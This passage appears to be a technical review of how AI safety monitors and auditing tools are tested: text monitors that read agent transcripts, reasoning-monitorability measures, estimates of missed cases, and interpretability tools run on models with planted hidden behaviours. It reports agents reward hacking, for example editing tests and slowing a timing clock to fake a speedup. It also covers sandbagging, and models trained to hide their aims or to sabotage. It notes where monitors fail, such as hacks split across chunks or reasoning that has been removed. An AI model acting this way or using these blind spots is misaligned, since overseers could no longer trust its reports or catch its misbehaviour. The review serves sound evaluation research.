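- **Harmless inputs of every length.** If only the harmful inputs are long, a maximum-based probe looks excellent. The harmful requests should also appear at the start, middle and end.
- **Conversations that come close to harm.** These should include harmless passages within harmful sessions, such as refusals. Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 21% of the passages labelled harmless in harmful sessions, compared with 0.8% in wholly harmless ones. When the researchers inspected the flagged passages, many seemed to be harmful after all, so these labels need particular care.
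- **Traffic from sources absent from the training data.** A threshold can behave very differently there.

Testers should report the false-alarm rate for each data source separately. Alfano and colleagues' 5% threshold flagged 5.4% of the harmless sessions in the main test set. The rate was 2.5% for synthetic sessions, 6.9% for deployment data and 19.3% for agent sessions from the security company Gray Swan, although that last figure is very uncertain. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from a separate collection, the rate was 0.56%.

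Each group also has to be large enough. Kramár and colleagues' rates for harmless security conversations are all multiples of about 1.64%, which suggests the set contained only 61 conversations. The difference between the window probe's 11.5% and the plain average's 8.2% would then be just two conversations.

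## Text monitors that read agent transcripts

A text monitor is a language model that reads the transcript of an AI agent's work and gives it a suspicion score. The transcript contains the agent's commands, their output and sometimes its written reasoning. Unlike a probe, a text monitor needs no access to the agent's activations. Researchers have mostly tested such monitors on two kinds of misbehaviour, reward hacking and sandbagging. In reward hacking, an agent gets a high score without doing the task, for example by editing the tests its code has to pass. In sandbagging, an agent deliberately does worse than it could.

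### From transcript to score

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a typical prompt for a monitor. The prompt explains reward hacking and how the task's grader works, lists ways to manipulate the grader, defines a scale from 0 to 10, and then gives the transcript. Different models use different parts of the scale, so each monitor needs its own alarm threshold for each kind of task.

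Long transcripts may not fit into one prompt. In *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, the monitors read a transcript in chunks. Each chunk starts with the transcript's first five messages so that the monitor always has the task. A trick whose steps fall into different chunks could still look harmless in each one.

METR's monitors also seldom gave scores between 0 and 10, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. For example, if 8% of harmless runs score 10, no threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

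### Four test sets

METR built MALT because it was using monitors in its own evaluations and had no labelled cases to test them on. The dataset has 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts. Of these, 1,505 come from runs where METR prompted the agent to misbehave, mostly by sandbagging, and 103 contain unprompted reward hacking.

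GPT-5 was METR's best monitor. METR estimates that its staff can review false alarms on about 5% of harmless runs. At that false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The monitors missed some obvious cases. In one, an agent that had to make a program faster instead made the clock that timed it run 1,000 times slower. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and wrongly described the agent's changes as only valid optimisations.

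Three test sets from 2026 concentrate on coding and research tasks:

- **Terminal Wrench.** Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, told three models to pass automatic checks without solving the task as intended. After more than 40,000 trials on 1,860 public tasks, they had 331 tasks with confirmed loopholes.
- **TRACE.** Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, had Claude Opus 4.5 write whole conversations between a user and a coding agent, with or without one of 54 kinds of hack. Three software engineers reviewed them and accepted about 81%.
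- **HackBench.** Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, collected transcripts of agents doing machine learning research. In 41 of them the agent had hacked of its own accord. In another 128, a language model inserted hacking commands into an honest transcript and changed the later output to match. The monitor has to name the exact commands.

| Test set | Misbehaving runs | Harmless runs | Who checked the labels | Best reported result |
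|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALT (reviewed part) | 1,676 | 1,014 | People | 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging caught at 5% false positives |
| Terminal Wrench | 3,632 | 2,352 | A language model, with spot checks by people | 82% caught at 5% false positives |
| TRACE | 268 | 249 | Three engineers | Macro F1 of 45% on single transcripts, 63% in groups |
| HackBench | 169 | 0 | Two language models and people | F1 of 65% at naming the commands |

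Half of the transcripts in HackBench are longer than a million characters, and the median transcript contains one hacking command. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the hacks (recall), and 70% of the items it flagged were correct (precision). GLM-5.2, the model that inserted the artificial hacks, came last with an F1 of 32%, a score that combines precision and recall. HackBench contains no harmless transcripts, so it can't be used to measure how often a monitor would flag an honest agent.

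*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) merged eleven public datasets and tested six inexpensive models on six of them with a single prompt. The best model had an AUROC of 0.962 on the pooled data from these six datasets. The table gives accuracy for the five models run on all six datasets.

| Monitor | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on the other four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 82.5% | 95.9% |
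| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 83.0% | 73.6% |

MALT and TRACE are the two datasets in which agents use tools over many turns, as they do in ordinary work. The drop may have other causes, because these datasets also differ from the rest in their tasks and kinds of hack. The drop may also understate the difficulty of long transcripts, because Quan and colleagues excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, including 153 of the 572 MALT transcripts they had selected.

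### Does a failed attempt count?

A cheating agent may edit a test and still fail the task. *BenchShield* (2026) notes that benchmarks disagree on whether to call this reward hacking. METR counts attempts, while Bercovich and colleagues count only hacks that earned the reward. The narrower definition leaves out 1,441 runs in which agents were told to cheat but didn't earn the reward. Quan and colleagues excluded these runs as ambiguous, but Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, used most of them as harmless examples. Correctly flagging a failed attempt may therefore count as a detection on one test set and a false alarm on another.

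Some researchers avoid judgement calls by building the label into the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes in tasks, and a program detects whether the agent uses them. These labels are reliable but cover only the loopholes the researchers thought to plant. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a hidden program recomputes the agent's score on unseen data. If the visible score passes the threshold and the hidden one doesn't, a panel checks whether the agent exploited the evaluation.

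### Prompted and natural misbehaviour

Agents seldom misbehave unprompted, so most test cases come from agents that researchers told to misbehave. Such an agent tends to mention its instructions. In Terminal Wrench, the instruction to cheat also appears in the first message of every hacking transcript and in none of the honest ones. Belenky and colleagues found that a classifier that only counted words in the first two actions had an AUROC of about 0.97. GPT-5.4, the monitor that Bercovich and colleagues used, had the same score, so its result on these transcripts is weak evidence of its ability to recognise cheating.

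Bercovich and colleagues also tested two edited versions of the transcripts. In the first, a language model removed the instruction and rewrote the agent's messages to avoid mentioning hacking. GPT-5.4 caught 62% of the hacks in this version at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 82% in the unedited transcripts. In the second, GPT-5.4 saw only the commands and their output, and it caught 44%. Belenky and colleagues flagged 34% of the rewritten transcripts for leftover references to the assignment.

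METR dealt with the same problem by having Claude Sonnet 4 edit the reasoning, for example by changing "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". METR put the reasoning from harmless runs through the same procedure, so that traces of editing would not reveal which runs were sabotage. However, the agents still announce their plans in the edited reasoning, and a model that really wanted to sabotage a task might not do so.

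Hiding the agent's reasoning from METR's monitors had little effect on their detection of reward hacking, which has to appear in the code, but made them worse at detecting sandbagging. In Quan and colleagues' tests, removing the reasoning helped the small model Qwen3.5-4B, raising its AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85, but hurt the stronger Qwen 3.5 Flash, whose AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.95.

Natural cases avoid these artefacts, but they are few and lack variety. METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so its 78% figure comes almost entirely from prompted runs. Its reward-hacking cases, however, are natural, because prompting agents to hack did not work well. MALT therefore can't show whether natural misbehaviour is harder to detect than prompted misbehaviour of the same kind.

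Natural hacks can be easier to detect than hacks written on request. One of Quan and colleagues' datasets, Countdown-Code, contains unprompted hacks in which the agent removes a check from the test file. Four of the five monitors in the table above classified at least 98% of its transcripts correctly. TRACE, which a language model wrote on request, was much harder. Detection seems to depend more on how plainly a hack shows in the transcript than on whether somebody asked for it.

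### Comparing attempts at the same task

A task that looks suspicious can mislead someone testing a monitor. In a hypothetical example, agents attempt two tasks ten times each, and the monitor gives all ten attempts at a given task the same score.

| | Hacking runs | Honest runs | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, easy to cheat on | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Task B, hard to cheat on | 1 | 9 | 2 |

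Pairing each of the 10 hacking runs with each of the 10 honest runs gives 100 pairs. The hacking run has the higher score in 81 pairs, the lower score in one, and the same score in 18. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, even though the monitor does no better than chance within each task.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by calculating the AUROC separately for each programming problem and averaging the results. This requires both honest and cheating attempts at the same problem, which the paper had for 239 of its 315 test problems. Its detector is mainly an activation probe, but the same scoring works for a text monitor.

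A matched pair of honest and hacking runs on the same task can still contain a giveaway. In Terminal Wrench, the runs in a pair differ in whether the prompt contains the instruction to cheat.

A monitor can also read several transcripts at once. Deshpande and colleagues tested this because a common training method makes a model attempt each task several times. They showed monitors one, five or ten transcripts at a time. GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 45% on single transcripts and 63% on groups. The score, which the researchers call the detection rate, is a macro F1, the average of the F1 for hacks and the F1 for harmless runs. Random guessing would score about 50% on TRACE, which has nearly equal numbers of hacks and harmless runs, so GPT-5.2 did worse than guessing on single transcripts.

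The monitors' excessive trust explains at least part of this. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when it read transcripts singly, but it missed most of the hacks. It improved by 34 percentage points when it read transcripts in groups of ten. Monitors often accepted a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted it. The prompt may matter too, since Quan and colleagues' cheaper monitors read the MALT and TRACE transcripts one at a time and classified about 80% of them correctly.

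Groups helped more when most of the transcripts were harmless. The method would therefore be weakest once an agent in training has learned to cheat on most attempts.

### Can a monitor tell from the reasoning?

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) presents a narrower test of whether a model's written reasoning contains enough information for a monitor to work out what influenced the model. According to *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), researchers give the model the same questions with and without a change to the input, such as an added hint, to measure its effect on the answers. A monitor then reads the reasoning, but not the final answer, and judges whether the change influenced the model.

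Here the researchers know what they changed but not which answers the change caused. Suppose a model picks answer C in 30 of 100 runs without a hint and in 80 of 100 runs with one. At least 50 of the 80 answers are due to the hint, but the other 30 might have been C anyway. A monitor that correctly flagged only 50 would appear to have missed 30. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes this objection to the original measure and adds that a monitor with a higher score isn't necessarily better at detecting the answers that the hint caused.

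MonitorBench, a later test suite used in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), corrects for this. It divides the share of C answers that the monitor flags by the smallest share that the hint must have caused, and caps the result at 1. In the example, the second share is 50/80, so a monitor that flags 50 of the 80 scores 1. But a monitor that flags all 80 also scores 1, so the measure needs a false-alarm rate beside it. OpenAI's tests use a geometric mean for this purpose:

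g-mean = √(sensitivity × specificity)

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced cases that the monitor does not flag. A monitor that flags everything has a specificity of 0, so its g-mean is also 0.

Small effects are also hard to distinguish from chance, as when a hint raises the number of C answers from three in ten to four in ten. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of OpenAI's test datasets with a new filter that reduces the influence of such noisy questions.

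Other researchers have since used the tests on new kinds of model. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares Google's Gemma with DiffusionGemma, a version that generates text by a different method, and finds that monitors can read the two about equally well. One planned comparison could not be made because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the only public dataset of its type.

### Cases that nobody has found

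Like a set of confirmed lies, a collection of natural misbehaviour contains only the cases that somebody found. Suppose agents cheat in 200 runs and a monitor flags 120 of them, which reviewers confirm. If those 120 runs become the test set, the monitor's recall on it is 100%, although its true recall is 60%. The set also distorts other monitors' scores, because it leaves out the 80 runs the first monitor missed.

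METR looked for reward hacking in several ways, including unusual scores, keywords such as "cheating" and "hack", and automated classification. This is better than relying on a single monitor, and it found obvious cases that METR's monitors had missed. But an agent that cheats, gets an ordinary score and uses none of the keywords could escape most of these searches. METR estimates that 6% of the 8,229 transcripts it presumed harmless without review, or about 490, are mislabelled. That is more than the number of natural cases in the labelled set, though many may show only mild behaviour.

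Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to find candidates for the 41 natural cases in HackBench, then tested the same model as a monitor. It had the second-highest recall, 69%. Choosing the natural cases this way may have raised its recall, although most of HackBench consists of inserted hacks.

Jiang and colleagues measured how much a first screening can miss. At first, they judged only runs that passed the visible tests or changed those tests. When they checked the other groups of runs, they found failed attempts to cheat. Judging those groups in full added 8,413 cases, about a quarter of the final 34,273.

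*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* studies 8,600 real coding transcripts. Cases from ordinary use are more realistic, but finding them doesn't show how many others the search missed. People can estimate that by reading a random sample of unflagged runs, though the sample may need to be large. Suppose that a monitor has found 100 cheating runs and left 10,000 runs unflagged. If people read 300 of the unflagged runs and find no cheating, the rate of cheating among unflagged runs could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, which would mean 100 missed cases. The monitor's recall could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 100%. To show that it is at least 90%, they would have to read about 2,700 unflagged runs and find no cheating.

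### Estimating the missed cases from overlap

Capture-recapture, the ecologists' calculation that came out too low for the bugs in model checkers, needs no such sample. Suppose that a keyword search finds 60 cheating runs and a monitor finds 50, with 30 in common. The monitor found half of the keyword search's 60 cases. If the two methods work independently, it should also have found about half of all cases, so its 50 finds imply a total of 100. In general,

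N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each method found and m is the overlap. Together the methods found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 cases, so about 20 are missing. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses a variant by Chapman, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 99 here. It also recalls that Eick and colleagues brought the idea to software engineering by treating each inspector's list of defects as one capture. A recent application is *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026).

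The estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same easy cases. In the next example, each method finds 80% of the obvious cases and 10% of the subtle ones, and their detections are independent within each group.

| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that exist | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by the first method | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Found by the second method | 80 | 10 | 90 |
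| Found by both | 64 | 1 | 65 |

The formula gives 90 × 90 / 65 ≈ 125 cases. The two methods found 115, so only about 10 seem to be missing, but 85 actually are. The overlap is large because when one method finds an obvious case, the other is likely to find it too. At the extreme, neither method can detect some cases, and the counts of 60, 50 and 30 would be the same if another 100 of these existed.

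Belenky and colleagues' results can be used to check the formula against a known total. They trained one small classifier on full transcripts and another on transcripts without the agent's reasoning. Of 167 known hacks, the first caught 143, the second caught 74, and both caught 67. The formula estimates a total of 158 hacks, which would mean that 8 escaped both classifiers, but the actual number was 17.

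False alarms raise the estimate instead. If 10 of the monitor's 50 finds are harmless runs outside the overlap, the correct estimate is 60 × 40 / 30 = 80, not 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, so people should confirm the finds before counting them.

Two language models make a poor pair of monitors. On TRACE, the three best monitors agreed with each other on about 91% of verdicts, so they probably miss many of the same hacks. A monitor and a hidden re-scoring of the agent's work rely on different evidence, so they are less likely to miss the same hacks, although both could miss a failed attempt to cheat.

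## Interpretability tools tested on models with planted behaviour

Interpretability tools examine a network's internal workings to find out how it reaches its answers or what tendencies it has learned. Researchers can test these tools by planting a known mechanism or a hidden tendency in a network and checking whether the tool finds it without help. They then know what the tool should find, whereas ordinary transcripts contain an unknown number of missed cases. However, the way researchers plant the behaviour can make it easier to find, as with planted solutions in SAT formulas.

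### Small networks with a known circuit

The simplest targets are small versions of the transformer, the type of network used in language models. A transformer consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a particular task.

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program directly into a transformer's weights, so the tester knows the circuit exactly. But unlike ordinary networks, these have mostly zero weights and use only a small part of their activations for the task.

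Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained new networks to follow such programs. Suppose a program adds a and b and multiplies the sum by c, and the researchers assign the sum to one component of the network. For the input (1, 2, 3), the correct output is 9. They then replace this component's activations with those from another input, (4, 1, 5), where the sum is 5. If the component carries the sum, the output should become 5 × 3 = 15, and training pushes the network towards that result.

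Components with no assigned role might still affect the output, so Gupta and colleagues also swapped the activations of those components and trained the network to keep its answer unchanged. They trained their 16 main networks, out of 86 in the full collection, until every validation example passed both tests. When they set activations to zero instead of swapping them, components outside the circuit did affect the output. The circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, although many interpretability researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

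### What circuit-finding tools got right and wrong

A circuit-finding tool scores every connection, and AUROC measures how reliably the true connections outrank the others. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods. ACDC, which tests connections by removing them and keeps those that matter, did clearly better than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of the network to keep. Earlier comparisons, on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two.

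Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Plain EAP did poorly, but a version that combines gradients from several steps did about as well as ACDC. The test may have put plain EAP at a disadvantage because the specially trained networks had very small gradients.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained one network with a known circuit for a much-studied task. Given "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", the network should continue with "Anna". They also tested the methods on GPT-2, whose true circuit is unknown. For GPT-2, they kept only the highest-scoring connections, replaced the signals on the rest with those from an altered sentence, and measured how far the network's preference for the right name differed from that of the whole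 network. A difference of 0 means the circuits behaved like the whole network at every size tested.

| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2: mismatch (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP with several gradient steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Exact patching was the best method at reproducing GPT-2's behaviour but did worse than random at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may have hurt its results. It also tests each connection separately. If two connections carry the same information and the network uses whichever signal is stronger, removing either one alone changes nothing and both score zero, even though removing both destroys the answer. The known-circuit result comes from a single network, so the exact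 ranking may not hold elsewhere, but it shows that a method can reproduce GPT-2's behaviour well and still fail to find a known circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026) adds that the choice of replacement signal can reverse the ranking of methods.

Since then, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) has reported good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose effects are unstable. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on known circuits to recognise circuits in new transformers. Its median AUROC on 16 held-out cases was 0.946. A method they fitted to each transformer separately, without using known circuits, reached 0.950.

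These scores apply to small networks that each run one algorithm. A tool trained on known circuits may also have learned quirks of how researchers build these networks. When Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 more cases to the collection, only 8 passed their check, so the collection favours algorithms that this kind of training can install.

### A hidden aim and four blind teams

In larger models, researchers usually plant a tendency instead of a complete circuit. Anthropic's study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) used a language model trained to seek high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's replies during training. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim, called reward-model sycophancy. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the aim, according to *AuditBench*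 (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions d₁, …, d_m and rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Most of the numbers z are zero for any given token. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it from the texts that activate it, such as legal terms or DNA sequences. The study also introduced a prompting trick in which the model writes the user's next message, which may reveal information that the model conceals when it replies as the assistant.

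The teams' success is more convincing because they didn't know the answer, but the study tested only one model. The same people can't repeat the test once they know the answer, so later researchers replaced them with AI agents.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours include flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and hard-coding the expected test results when a programming problem is impossible. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. The stronger method, KTO, also penalises examples of confessions.

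An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 tool set-ups. Each time, after writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user-message sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
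| Chat and prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and one of these three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. Prefilling forces the model to begin its reply with chosen words. The helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them and returns the results. Honesty steering adds a direction to the activations meant to make the model more honest.

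The ten-guess limit is lenient. An agent that knew the published list of 14 behaviours could name the same ten for every model and succeed with 71% of them, more than any tool achieved. Haiku 4.5 came out before the list, but newer agents may have seen it in training.

Tools that read or changed the model's activations never matched the best prompting tools. They helped most on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On KTO-trained models, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average for any type of model.

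The best reported result for sparse autoencoders was on a model with a bias against AI regulation, where they raised the agent's success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. The model's active features concerned AI governance, which led the agent to ask about that subject. But the researchers had developed their tools on 12 models that included this one, and text completion with a helper succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

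The training method affected success about as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest, which was trained on conversations and then with KTO. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### When good evidence does not help the agent

Some tools produced useful evidence in separate tests but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it:

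- **The agent doesn't use the tool well.** In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. On document-trained models whose behaviour the helper version reliably revealed, the agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs.
- **The tool distracts the agent.** Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then followed these false leads.
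- **The agent doesn't draw the right conclusion.** On the model that hard-codes test results, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding.

Haiku 4.5 is a small, older model, and a stronger agent might narrow this gap. But checking only whether a tool's output contains a clue would not have revealed the problem.

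AuditBench also can't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included benign models. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two benign ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour. Two benign models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. An auditor who flagged three quarters of benign models would still clear both about 6% of the time.

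### Randomised networks as a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar control for interpretability tools, which is to run them on a network with random weights. If a tool's findings on that network are equally convincing, its findings on the trained network are not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

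A tester can run the tool on the trained network and on 20 randomised versions. If training made no difference to the tool's score, the trained network would have a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8%) of scoring highest. This requires no retraining, because the tester can randomise part of the network, or keep the network and shuffle the labels.

Some common measures of how interpretable a sparse autoencoder's features are can fail to distinguish a trained model from a randomised control. To score a feature, a language model describes the texts that activate it, and the same or another model uses that description to predict where else the feature will be active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on normal and randomised versions of Pythia, a family of language models. The two versions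 of the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, had similar scores. For the smallest model, the trained version scored higher.

Features in randomised networks mostly responded to one token or a few at every depth, whereas in trained networks, features in later layers responded to more varied tokens. A randomised network still passes on information about its input, so a feature that detects the word "cat" may be real, but its high score is not evidence of learned computation.

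Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Their partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes to a model's answers, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. However, the version that came closest overall let its directions move considerably from their random starting points. They only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to those points, so a direction could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to where it started. When the directions were fixed in place, the score for targeted changes fell to about 0.6.

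The same study also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200, some common and some rare. Four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance, which would normally look like success, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The features they found were almost all among the most common, which is a bad sign for auditors looking for rare behaviour.

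Random directions may be enough for some purposes. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that a method for detecting fine-tuning still worked after random directions replaced the trained autoencoder. The study tested only one set of random directions.

### Traces of narrow training

Planted behaviour may be unrealistically easy to find. Researchers usually plant it by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 such models. They ran each model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

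δ = average of (activation after − activation before)

They then converted δ into words and added it to the model's activations while the model was writing. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist with δ added, it wrote about baking cakes.

An agent based on GPT-5 received this information and tried to work out what each model had learned. Other agents could only chat with the model before and after fine-tuning.

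| Agent | Prompts allowed | Found the broad subject | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The likely cause is overfitting. All the training texts share a subject, so a model can predict them better by representing that subject whatever the input. When Minder and colleagues removed the δ direction, the fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training texts, and two of the three tested became better at predicting unrelated text. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so this method would probably work poorly on a tendency learned from varied data.

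This objection counts more against successes than failures, because a tool that finds a planted behaviour may be detecting a trace that a natural one would lack, while a tool that misses an easy planted case is unlikely to do better on a natural one. AuditBench's tools did not compare activations before and after fine-tuning, so they did not use these traces directly. But narrow training may help explain why AuditBench's document-trained models were easier to audit. Their training documents all described the fictional model's behaviour, whereas the conversation-trained models were trained on one ordinary conversation for every example of the planted behaviour.

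Minder and colleagues' main remedy was to mix unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for finding only the broad subject. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Training on fewer texts had the same drawback, and suppressing the shared subject during training had only a limited effect.

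A model with faint traces may not have learned the planted behaviour, so testers need to check separately whether it did. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes also checking a model's general ability and the naturalness of its replies, because narrow training can damage both. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only seven passed, so a tool that finds nothing unusual in one of the other six may be correct.
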